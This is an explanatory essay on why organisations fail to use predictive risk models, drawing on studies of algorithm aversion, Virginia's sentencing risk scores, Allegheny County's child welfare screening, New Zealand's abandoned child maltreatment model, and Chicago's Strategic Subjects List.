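The history of CVSS counts against the view that models go unused because they fit decisions poorly. Federal agencies' use of both CVSS and SSVC depended heavily on rules. Agencies worked to severity-based deadlines for years because a directive required it, even though a severity score is a poor guide to which flaw to fix first. CISA published its own version of SSVC in 2022 but kept the severity-based deadlines in force until 2026.

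A list that answers the right question does not guarantee action either. CISA's list of known exploited flaws identifies the flaws attackers are using now, which security staff clearly need to know. Yet CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon, according to which organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. Staff may have fully agreed with the list but had too much work to fix the flaws faster.

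The view has a harder time explaining the behaviour of Boston's restaurant inspectors. One of their two algorithms was as simple as Little recommended and addressed their own task of finding serious violations, yet they passed over most of the restaurants it picked. A defender of the view could reply that the model was incomplete because it ignored fairness between neighbourhoods or cuisines. That may be true, but this reply makes the view hard to test, since almost any neglected model leaves out something its users care about.

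The Utrecht model for nausea after surgery gives the view some support. Outcomes improved only after the hospital added a treatment recommendation, which brought the output closer to the decision physicians had to make. But the model was already in use before then, since physicians had changed their prescribing in response to the score alone.

There is even less evidence that greater accuracy leads to more use. Van Calster and his colleagues blame poor methods and a lack of evaluation for the small effect of clinical models. Yet most of the models Arshi's team found in clinical use had no published test on outside patients. Doctors may adopt a score because it is familiar or easy to calculate.

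Little's later experience weakens his claim that managers reject what they do not understand, the third of his obstacles. By 2004, he wrote, more managers than ever were using models, many without realising it. Data companies sold grocery manufacturers estimates of how sales respond to price, and the managers who relied on these estimates called them "data", although a statistical model had produced them. Understanding seems to matter most when a manager has to approve each recommendation. Marshall Fisher, a model builder whom Little quotes, attributed most of his failures to giving such managers recommendations they could not understand.

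A model that covers everything the manager cares about may also give worse advice if guesses have to fill the gaps in the data. Little describes four pieces of research on models that relied on people's judgement for some of their numbers. Two were field experiments with a comparison group, one on how salespeople plan their time and one on competitive bidding, and both reported better decisions with the model. A laboratory study by Shelby McIntyre (1980) also found an improvement. But Dipankar Chakravarti, Andrew Mitchell and Richard Staelin (1981) ran two sets of laboratory experiments in which people who used such a model made worse decisions on average than people without one.

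The results may differ because salespeople know their own customers, while laboratory participants have to estimate how an unfamiliar market behaves. That would not explain McIntyre's result, however, and there are too few studies to resolve the conflict. As Little describes them, all four studies measured the quality of decisions made with a model. They therefore help show whether managers should use such models, but provide little evidence about whether managers would choose to.

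## The view that users set the score aside

A model can be accurate and address the right question but still have no effect on decisions, because the people who receive its scores prefer their own judgement. The case for blaming users starts with studies comparing formulas with experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 of them in 1954, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas predicted better. A later analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and outperformed the experts far more often than the experts outperformed them. If that is typical, staff who override a score usually make the decision worse.

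Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, recount this history and then test why people still choose the weaker forecaster.

### Losing confidence in a model after seeing it err

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They read the application data of real past students and predicted each student's final percentile rank in the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

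The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 predictions and the true results. A third made predictions and also saw the model's, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

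The model predicted better than the participants but was far from perfect. In practice it missed by 23 percentiles on average, while the participants missed by 27. In the paid round, its predictions would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

People who had watched the model predict were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than they did. Across all five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

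The effect also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Their error on the ranking task was nearly twice the model's. But in the smaller of the two airline experiments, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform the human.

Unrealistic expectations may partly explain why users set a model's score aside. In the largest experiment, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Participants also thought that people were better than models at learning from mistakes, and someone who believes a model cannot learn may expect it to repeat its errors. Dietvorst and his co-authors later studied letting users adjust the forecast as a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*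 (2018).

Seeing the model make errors only partly explained why participants rejected it. Many kept the model after watching it err, and others rejected it without having seen it at all. The participants' only aim was to be accurate enough to earn a bonus, so choosing the worse forecaster was clearly a mistake, but staff who set a score aside at work may have other aims.

### Algorithm appreciation

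Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

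The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. At 45%, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would change their guess to 152. The gap was similar for forecasts of a song's place in the charts (37% against 21%) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

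The two sets of experiments differ mainly in whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants had not, and neither had Dietvorst's control groups, which either preferred the model or were indifferent. The findings are therefore compatible. People tend to trust an algorithm at first and lose confidence when they see it fail.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends, to a lesser extent, on whose judgement they would otherwise use. Logg and colleagues repeated the control condition of the airline task with 403 people, and 88% bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when it was their own.

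Professional experience also affects how people use advice. The team put four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave advice more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

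Most workplaces resemble the conditions in which trust was lower, because staff have years of experience, see some of a model's errors and compare its scores with their own judgement. But if experienced people discount advice from any source, explaining the model better may achieve little.

### Virginia's judges

Workplace evidence is harder to interpret than experimental evidence. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, but they may also have been better run in other ways.

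Virginia's courts provide a closer test. In July 2002 the state introduced a points-based risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whose sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. Legislators wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

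Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed the recommendation in 44% of cases. Prosecutors share the responsibility, because most convictions come from guilty pleas and they negotiate many of the sentences. According to the American Constitution Society's policy brief *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of eligible offenders who avoided jail or prison was 34% before the score was introduced and 33% afterwards.

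The score did influence sentences. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The two groups hardly differed in other ways, so the recommendation probably caused the gap. But judges also became harsher towards people without the recommendation, which offset the leniency towards those who had it and left the overall incarceration rate unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

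Judges also relied on the score less over time, following 45% to 50% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment in the early years and 35% to 40% in later years. In a statewide survey, 38% of judges said they relied mainly on their own experience, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." This decline fits Dietvorst's experiments, but the novelty may have worn off, or judges may have learned that the score predicted little. It explained less than 2% of the variation in reoffending among people who were not locked up, although people in the top tenth of scores reoffended at a rate about 14 percentage points higher than those in the bottom tenth.

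Age accounts for many of the overrides. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only 9. Judges spared defendants under 23 from jail or prison 6 to 7 percentage points more often than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation found that if judges had always followed the score, young defendants' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of the actual 4.

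Courts have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. A judge can therefore accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose probation. In the journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the overrides as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

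The 2019 paper also examined whether judges knew something about risk that the score missed. The researchers used machine learning to build a second risk score with a fuller criminal history, and found no sign that judges were more lenient to defendants it rated as safer. Both scores came from official records, however, so the check would miss anything a judge learned only in the courtroom.

Some overrides appear to reflect racial bias. Among defendants without a recommendation for an alternative punishment, judges were about three percentage points less likely to show leniency to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Judges in Kentucky also varied in how far they followed a risk tool. Albright found that the tool's lenient recommendations widened the gap in bail decisions there between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

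### Breast cancer clinicians

More than 60 models predict how breast cancer patients will fare, but only a few are widely used. Binuya, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, interviewed 16 Dutch clinicians about what leads them to start using a model, then surveyed 146. Of those surveyed, 137 used models at least occasionally. They rated possible reasons for starting to use one from 0 (not important) to 10 (very important).

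| Reason for starting to use a model | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Available online | 9 |
| Free to use | 9 |
| Useful for clinical decisions | 9 |
| Tested on outside patients | 8 |
| Used by colleagues | 8 |
| Agrees with the clinician's gut feeling | 7 |
| Built into the patient record system | 6 |

These clinicians care whether a model's forecast matches their gut feeling, but they care more about access and cost. One interviewee disliked working with PREDICT, the best-known model, because its forecasts seemed too optimistic for some tumours. This distrust may be justified, since another interviewee pointed out that any forecast of long-term survival comes from patients treated at least ten years ago.

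The survey has limited value for explaining non-use because only nine respondents never used models. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked for people who already knew about such models, so clinicians who had dismissed them would seldom have taken part. Respondents may also understate the influence of instinct when they list their reasons. Among the nine non-users, the radiologists said models had little relevance to their work, and some found them redundant beside clinical guidelines. One cancer specialist complained that patients often interpreted the results differently.

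*Process evaluation of the Bridging the Age Gap in Breast Cancer* reports similar findings from a trial that logged use of an online prediction tool for choosing treatments for older women. The hospitals trained 91 staff, and 27 clinicians opened the tool a total of 324 times. Common reasons for not using it were that the patient had already decided or that the clinic had no internet access, neither of which concerns trust in the model.

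### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

Overriding a wrong score is good judgement if staff can recognise the error. An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to check whether they can. Call screeners on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from official records to reflect the chances that the child would be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score was 18 or more, the system labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

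A software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low, though most errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They left out cases that the law required the county to investigate.

Screeners did not ignore the score. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. But the mix of reports they investigated changed, with the share rising from 58% to 71% among those whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory.

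They did not follow the score blindly either. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they accepted for services more than half of the cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

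De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners caught errors because they could still read the correct information in the family's records and had learned the job without a score. Staff who join later may be less able to catch errors and more prone to automation bias, the habit of following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

The study's standard for a good decision is the corrected score, which draws on the same records that the screeners could read. It therefore shows that people can catch a data fault when they have the data in front of them. It is weaker evidence that they can improve on a model that is working as intended. The findings on services help, because a social worker had visited the home, but they cover only the families whom screeners chose to investigate.

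### Telling bias from knowledge

Staff who override a score are using knowledge the model lacks if the cases they move down the list turn out to be less serious than others with the same score. An organisation can check this only if it knows what happened in the cases it set aside, and it usually doesn't. A child welfare agency, for example, learns most about the families it investigates, and Virginia cannot observe whether a person in prison would have reoffended if free.

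One solution is to investigate a random sample of the overridden cases. Suppose a model gives 200 families the same high score. Screeners investigate 120 of them, find a serious problem in 36 (30%) and drop the other 80. The agency then investigates a random 40 of those 80.

| Serious problems among the 40 | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| 4 (10%) | The screeners knew something that the score missed |
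| 12 (30%) | The screeners chose no better than chance |
| 18 (45%) | The screeners tended to drop the more serious cases |

A real agency would want a larger sample, because with 40 cases chance can easily move the result by seven points either way. It would also have to pay for investigations that its staff thought unnecessary.

The same follow-up can help detect bias. If screeners drop white families' cases more often than Black families' cases with the same score, and serious problems later turn out to be more common among the dropped white families than the dropped Black families, the screeners probably needed less reason to drop a white family's case. Without the follow-up, unequal override rates are only a warning sign, because the screeners may have had relevant information about the families.

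Outcome data cannot show whether staff were right to override a score when their aim differs from the model's. Virginia's judges would do badly on this check because the young people they spared were more likely to reoffend, but the judges may have accepted that risk deliberately. In Boston, restaurant inspectors' overrides did not increase the number of violations found, but this does not show whether the inspectors were trying to be fair to neighbourhoods.

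In such cases an organisation needs staff to write down their reasons when they make the decision. Virginia required judges to justify sentences outside the guidelines. But the risk score only widened the range of sentences that the guidelines allowed, so a judge who ignored a recommendation for probation and gave the usual jail term did not have to explain why. It also helps to record staff's own judgement before they see the score, as Logg's team did with its participants' first guesses. Without that record, the organisation cannot tell whether a decision that matches the score is one that staff would have made anyway.

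## The view that nobody can act on the score

Virginia's judges and Allegheny County's call screeners could act on a score if they agreed with it, but many people who receive a score cannot. A social worker may learn that a family is at high risk and have no programme to offer it. A project manager may know which fault is most likely to make the project fail and have no budget to fix it. According to this view, models go unused because there is no person responsible for acting, no money, no service that works, or no public consent to the use of scores at all.

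One argument for this view is that a computer can score another thousand people for almost nothing once the data are in place, but helping them takes staff. Another is that an organisation that has scored people will have to explain why it did nothing if one of them comes to harm. An organisation that cannot respond therefore has good reason not to calculate the scores. For such an organisation, neither a more accurate model nor better-trained staff would increase use of the model, because use depends on having a service that can respond to the scores.

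New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development provides a rough test of this view because it was working on several models at once. The ministry's *Predictive Modelling* describes two that were in operation by 2015. One predicted who would stay on welfare benefits for a long time, and case managers used it to decide who should get intensive help finding work. The other scored school leavers aged 15 to 17, and the ministry encouraged those above a cut-off to join a youth programme that an evaluation had found effective. A third model, which predicted child maltreatment, had no proven service linked to it, and the ministry never put it into operation.

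### New Zealand's model of child maltreatment

The third model began as university research. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012), in *Vulnerable Children*, asked whether records that the government already held could identify young children who would go on to have a "maltreatment finding" before they turned five. A maltreatment finding meant that a social worker had gathered enough evidence to conclude that abuse or neglect had occurred.

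The ministry gave the researchers linked benefit and child protection records, without identifying details, for 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006. All had been included in a family's main welfare benefit before the age of two. The model produced a new score whenever a child entered the benefit system or the family's circumstances changed, for example when a caregiver's new partner joined the household. This gave 103,397 periods on benefit, or "spells", to score. The researchers constructed 224 variables from the records, then used a statistical procedure to drop those that did not help to predict maltreatment or that duplicated others. Most of the remaining 132 described the caregivers and the other children in the family, including their past contact with child protection. The researchers set the model's weights using 70% of the sample and tested it on the other 30%.

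The model's "area under the curve" was 76%. This means that if you pick at random one spell that was followed by a maltreatment finding and one that was not, the model gives the first a higher score 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers called this "fair, approaching good" and likened it to the accuracy of mammograms in women without symptoms of breast cancer.

The area under the curve measures only how well a model ranks cases. The number of flagged children who go on to have a finding also depends on how common findings are and where the cut-off lies. About 13% of the children in the study had a finding by age five, compared with 48% of those in the riskiest tenth and around 2% of those in the safest tenth.

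### The two-year study and the minister's note

In October 2012 the government announced that it would develop and trial such a model if a feasibility study supported it. Children with scores above a cut-off would go to local Children's Teams, which brought together professionals from different agencies to support families before the state had to step in.

In *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), the ministry's researchers extended the model to nearly all newborns, since a model limited to families on benefits would stigmatise them. Of the 3,114 children born in 2007 whose scores were in the top 5%, 31% had a maltreatment finding by the age of five. The other 2,163 did not, although some of them may have suffered abuse that nobody discovered.

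In November 2014 officials proposed a two-year observational study to Anne Tolley, the new Minister for Social Development. A working group from several agencies had advised against scoring newborns in practice until there was capacity to respond and stronger evidence that the scores would help. To gather that evidence, the ministry would score all the children born in 2015, about 60,000, and then follow their records to see whether the predictions came true. It also wanted to learn whether the data would arrive in time to be useful and whether existing services were already finding the same children.

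Families would have received only the usual services. An independent safety board could have required the ministry to step in where the risk was very high. But according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), the briefing warned that information about a very high-risk child might sit in the system without anyone requesting or acting on it.

Tolley was asked only to note progress, but she wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the paper and ordered the study to stop. The ministry withdrew its ethics application before the committee had considered it. The decision became public eight months later, in July 2015. The ministry did go ahead with a separate test of the model for triage, in which social workers would see a score only after someone had reported concerns about a child.

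### Four readings of the decision

Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, interviewed Tolley and Brendan Boyle, the ministry's former chief executive. Tolley had understood the plan to mean that officials would withhold services from high-risk children for two years, which the ministry had not intended. Tim Dare, a philosopher who had reviewed the ethics of the model for the ministry, pointed this out in a newspaper article at the time. He wrote that the children would have received exactly the services they would have received without a study, and that politics had prevailed over science.

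Dare's reply answers that objection well, but the ministry attributes a different one to Tolley. It says she was concerned about generating risk scores in real time and then doing nothing beyond the usual services. That accurately describes the study, though Dare could still say that no child would have been worse off. The disagreement is over whether an agency that knows a child's score has a duty to act on it. Vaithianathan and her colleagues raised the same difficulty in 2012, when they asked how far the ministry would be to blame if a high-risk family turned down help and the child was later abused.

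Rhema Vaithianathan, the economist who led the model's development, did not support the observational study either. She told RNZ that the ministry would "wait and watch" until tragedies occurred, and would then have to explain that it had known of the risk since the children were born. She wanted the ministry to use the model somewhere under close scrutiny and measure whether abuse fell. But she blamed political caution for the model's fate. In *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* (2015), published by her university, AUT, she argued that restricting the model to children already reported amounted to a "no", and that governments everywhere avoided proactive use for fear of "risky political and ethical territory".

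A study of old records would have avoided the problem of duty, because nobody would have held a live score for a child in danger. The ministry could have waited until the children were two, calculated the scores they would have had at birth, and compared these with what had happened to them. The feasibility study had already done much the same for earlier births, which is why Vaithianathan doubted that a forward-looking study would add much. But old records are less useful for finding out whether data from several agencies would arrive quickly enough.

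Tolley had wider doubts about the model. She could not see what officials would do with a high score. The University of Auckland's *Sowing human values into the heart of AI* (2020) quotes her asking whether anyone wanted "people with clipboards knocking on people’s doors" to announce that their children would end up in prison. She also thought the model would add little, because people in a community know which families are in trouble. She told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that she could name the ten families in her own area that the ministry dealt with most.

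The feasibility study estimated that at least half of the high-scoring babies born in 2010 and 2011 were unknown to child protection at three months old, and that nobody had referred them to the main home-visiting programme. But for most of these babies, child protection already knew a sibling or another child in the family. Tolley may therefore have been right that officials knew the families, even where they had not yet noticed the baby.

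Boyle mostly blamed the ministry's preparation. He told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that an agency cannot "just superimpose something cutting edge" on established practice in such a sensitive area, and that it has to win its professionals' support. His team had struggled to interest social workers in a "background risk indicator", but got a better response when it talked about directing scarce services to the children who most needed them.

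Tolley and Boyle both thought public consent was missing. A 2011 government consultation on child protection drew almost 10,000 responses, but Ballantyne (2021), in *Not on My Watch!*, notes that none of its 43 questions referred directly to a predictive model, so the proposal surprised even some experts who had advised ministers. The ministry then commissioned three ethical reviews, including Dare (2013), in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, and had other experts check them. This built agreement among officials and academics, but not among the public. The ministry also asked the ethics committee to hear its application in secret, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*.

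When the plan came out, the organisations most likely to explain it to the public had misunderstood it. In *Predictive risk model in the prevention of child abuse*, UNICEF NZ congratulated Tolley on rejecting a test that involved "not intervening to protect a child at risk". The Children's Commissioner, an independent official, had the same impression. The ministry had left itself no time to correct the mistake before it became the accepted account.

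### Could anyone have followed up the high scores?

The 2012 research gives enough detail to estimate roughly how many staff would be required. As an illustration, Vaithianathan and her colleagues costed a home-visiting programme in which a nurse sees each child for an hour a week over two years. They assumed that a nurse makes five visits a day and spends 14 weeks of the year on training and leave. That leaves 38 weeks of 25 visits, or 950 visits a year, enough for about 18 children. They also assumed that half of the families would accept the offer. Because the programme lasts two years, it would serve two years' intake at once.

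| Families offered the programme | Children offered a place each year | Of whom, with a finding by age five if nothing changes | Nurses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% of spells | 1,425 | 681 | about 80 |
| Riskiest 20% of spells | 3,284 | 1,211 | about 180 |
| Riskiest 30% of spells | 5,398 | 1,624 | about 295 |

The number of nurses is extrapolated from the researchers' assumptions and leaves out managers, vehicles and training. For the middle row, the researchers put the cost at about NZ$13.5 million for each year's intake. If the programme cut maltreatment findings by 46%, as it had in a study overseas, it would prevent about 280 of them, at NZ$48,000 each. This looks like a reasonable bargain, but the model could not have produced any benefit unless the government had first hired the nurses.

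The Children's Teams could not take on work of this size. *Children's Teams Research Report*, an early assessment, found that they were working together better but had difficulty with funding and accountability. It expected staff capacity and gaps in services to need attention as the teams expanded. In October 2015, the opposition Labour Party's statement *Children’s teams left high and dry* (2015) said that agencies were struggling to staff the teams and were postponing referrals. Labour had a political interest in saying so, although it cited official documents it had obtained. *Children's Teams evaluation report*, published later by Oranga Tamariki, the children's ministry, found that families spoke highly of the teams but that structural barriers still hindered their work.

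There is therefore good evidence that capacity was short. It is less clear that the shortage explains why the ministry did not use the model, because a shortage is the usual reason for ranking people. If the teams had room for 300 more children, the ministry could have referred the 300 with the highest scores, which would probably have been a better choice than picking 300 some other way.

Two things weaken this objection. The teams already had more referrals than they could handle, so each child from the model's list might have displaced one a teacher or doctor was worried about. The ministry would also still have had scores for the children below the cut-off, so in the model's first year of use it would have known about thousands of babies at raised risk while offering them nothing.

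The feasibility study took a firm position on this, citing a 1968 principle of medical screening that it is unethical to screen people for a condition when there is too little capacity to treat those who have it. The principle makes sense when an authority looks for unreported problems, but it fits triage less well, because a social worker who takes a call about a child has to make a decision with or without a score. That may be why the working group wanted to postpone scoring newborns, while the plan to test the model on reported cases survived Tolley's intervention.

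### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 the Chicago police began a pilot of the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people whom a model rated at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The department passed the names to local commanders, who were supposed to take some preventive step, but it had no clear plan for helping the people on the list.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They also examined the city's homicide trend, interviewed police leaders and observed management meetings. People on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The pilot had no detectable effect on homicides across the city.

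The interviews suggest a reason. Commanders had little practical direction about what to do with the people on the list, and senior managers seldom followed up. The researchers think that some officers may have used the list, which was meant to help prevent violence, as a source of leads for solving shootings. The comparison was not randomised, so another possible reason is that the people on the list were already more involved in shootings, in ways the matching did not capture.

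Chicago's police had officers, money and legal powers, which is more than New Zealand's Children's Teams had, but they had no service for people in danger who were not under suspicion. Response capacity therefore has to mean capacity for the particular response a high score requires. Without it, staff are likely to do what they already know how to do, which for police officers is making arrests. Tolley's worry about clipboards also looks more reasonable than her critics allowed, because nobody had settled what a visit to a high-scoring family would involve.

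### Known risks that project managers left alone

Staff in private companies also leave known risks alone. *Bridging the Risk Gap* (Hall, 2014) covers 19 information systems projects at 11 global computer services companies. All the projects had gone badly wrong at some point, even though their managers followed a standard procedure for managing risk. The researchers chose 26 such incidents and asked the project managers and key engineers to list the risks that had contributed to each. They then asked what had happened to each risk before the incident.

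| Stage | Risks reaching this stage | Risks dropped here |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody could have known of the risk | 204 of 208 | – |
| The team identified it | 192 | 12 (6% of 204) |
| The team assessed how likely and serious it was | 158 | 34 (18% of 192) |
| Somebody actively managed it | 114 | 44 (28% of 158) |

Cranfield University's *The failure of conventional risk management*, a summary of this research, gives the same percentages but describes them loosely. It presents the 28% as a share of identified risks, when it is a share of the risks that the teams had both identified and assessed. The summary's other headline figure, that 44% of knowable risks (90 of 204) went unmanaged, includes risks that the teams never identified or never assessed. The teams had identified and assessed just under half of those 90.

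Hall's account of the last stage only partly supports the view that nobody could act. Some managers felt powerless, often because they had no resources to respond with. Others kept quiet about risks because they wanted clients to see them as competent, and others put off spending money on a problem that had not happened yet. These last two groups may have been able to act and chosen not to. The view gains some support from the fact that, after an incident, managers often received resources they believed they had previously been denied. If they remember correctly, the money existed, but the companies would release it only after the damage.

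The percentages would probably look different for a typical project. The researchers selected projects that had run into trouble, and a risk that somebody had managed successfully would seldom have led to an incident. The interviewees were also recalling failures for which they might be blamed. In a related study of 21 projects at ten organisations, Kutsch and his co-authors found an even wider gap. In most of those projects, nobody took charge of more than half the risks the team had formally assessed.

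### Systems that governments cancelled

Tolley stopped a study before the ministry had used its model, but governments also withdraw systems that are already running. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) documents 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, in areas such as child welfare, policing and benefit fraud detection. The most common reason was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked. Other reasons included legal action, protests by campaign groups and critical press coverage.

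These findings only partly support the view. Lawsuits and protests show that an agency can lose public consent after building and paying for a system. Doubts about effectiveness fit better with the explanation that the model predicted the wrong outcome, or predicted the right one badly. The collection also cannot show how often each reason applies to unused models in general, because organisations rarely announce that they have dropped one.

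Ballantyne describes an earlier example from England, where the government built a national index of children called ContactPoint. It held basic details of every child and of the professionals working with them, and let staff flag a cause for concern. The index did not rank anyone, but it drew objections about privacy and state surveillance from the start, and a newly elected government shut it down in 2010. The staff and budget were in place, but public consent was weak.

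### Where staff and authority were available

New Zealand's other trial is harder to explain this way. After 2014 the ministry went on developing the model for triage, where the missing service mattered much less because social workers at a national contact centre were already taking reports about children, had the legal authority to act on them, and had to decide about every case anyway. The ministry planned to give one group of social workers written accounts of past cases, and another group the same accounts plus training and a score. It would then compare both groups' decisions with those of an expert panel.

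According to Vine's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017), the project's October 2017 report concluded that using the model could improve decisions. The gain in accuracy was similar across ethnic groups, but the model would have referred more Māori children than social workers already did, and the researchers could not explain why. They recommended early discussions with Māori academics and service providers. That month officials wrote that no decisions about using the model had been made. By then a new government was reviewing the "social investment" policy under which the work had begun. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin date the model's end to the reaction that Tolley set off in 2015.

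A defender of the view can reply that the triage model still lacked public consent, given the concern about Māori children, and an owner, since responsibility had moved to a new children's ministry. Both points are reasonable. But if defenders can cite a missing owner, budget, service or consent, they can explain almost any case in which an organisation drops a model. The explanation is more informative when someone identifies in advance which of the four is missing, as the working group did in 2014.

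The view also does not fit the case of Boston's restaurant inspectors well. They could visit any restaurant on the algorithms' lists and had time to do so, but they mostly visited restaurants they had chosen themselves.

Allegheny County is the closest comparison with the triage trial because Vaithianathan's team also built the county's score. Crampton reports in a 2023 column, *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*, that the county's system cut hospital admissions among children by a third in a randomised trial. Crampton, an economist at a New Zealand think tank, was arguing for the model, so the column is not a neutral account of the trial.

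New Zealand and Allegheny County both had a hotline, trained staff and the legal power to investigate, so response capacity does not explain why Allegheny adopted a score and New Zealand did not. Crampton argues that New Zealand runs child protection nationally, so one minister's decision applies to the whole country, while an American county can try a model by itself and others can copy it if it works. Allegheny also had officials who wanted to make better use of their data and could approve a model. In New Zealand, the minister who first backed the model left the post two years after announcing it, before anyone had tested it with social workers.

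## The view that the model was built for another purpose

Allegheny County's officials wanted a score that would help them decide which reports to investigate. Other organisations build a model because a law requires one or a funder expects one. If their staff then decide without it, the builders don't see this as a failure, because having the model already satisfies the law or the funder.

The best argument for this view is that some organisations keep paying for models that nobody follows. A company that built a model to improve its decisions and saw no decision change for several years would probably repair the model or drop it. Updating and filing the scores every year makes little sense unless somebody outside the company wants to see that they exist. The view also explains why the usual remedies of greater accuracy, better training or more staff can disappoint, since they will not make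 managers follow a score that they never meant to consult.

### Information as a signal

Martha Feldman and James March made the general argument in a 1981 paper, which Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises. They argued that people in organisations often "act first and receive requested information later". In the textbook account of a decision, by contrast, people gather the relevant information first and use all of it before asking for more.

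Some of their explanations are mundane. People receive more information than they can absorb, and the people who collect it are often not the ones who use it. Managers know that others will judge their decisions with hindsight, so they try to gather information on every possible outcome. Organisations also collect figures to watch for trouble, and most of the time there is none. A score that nobody acts on for a year may therefore still be worth having as a warning system.

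Information also goes unused when people distrust it. If departments compete for a safety budget, each has a reason to rate its own hazards highly, and a finance director who knows this may discount all the ratings.

But Feldman and March put most weight on appearances. Senior managers and outsiders can seldom tell whether a decision was wise when someone made it, but they can see whether that person commissioned an analysis. Information therefore serves as a sign of competence, and more of it suggests greater competence. A hospital board that buys a risk model reassures regulators and patients that it decides carefully, even if nobody looks at the results. *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie* (Abrahamson and Baumard, 2008) calls such displays "façades", which organisations put up for the people they depend on for resources. The global health organisations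 that used vaccine models mostly to show accountability and raise funds were putting up façades in this sense.

### Records that managers can defend later

In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, applied a similar argument to risk management. He distinguished primary risk, the harm itself, from secondary risk, the blame and loss that fall on whoever was supposed to prevent it. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money and reputation when the errors are discovered. Power argued that organisations of all kinds were devoting a growing share of their effort to secondary risk.

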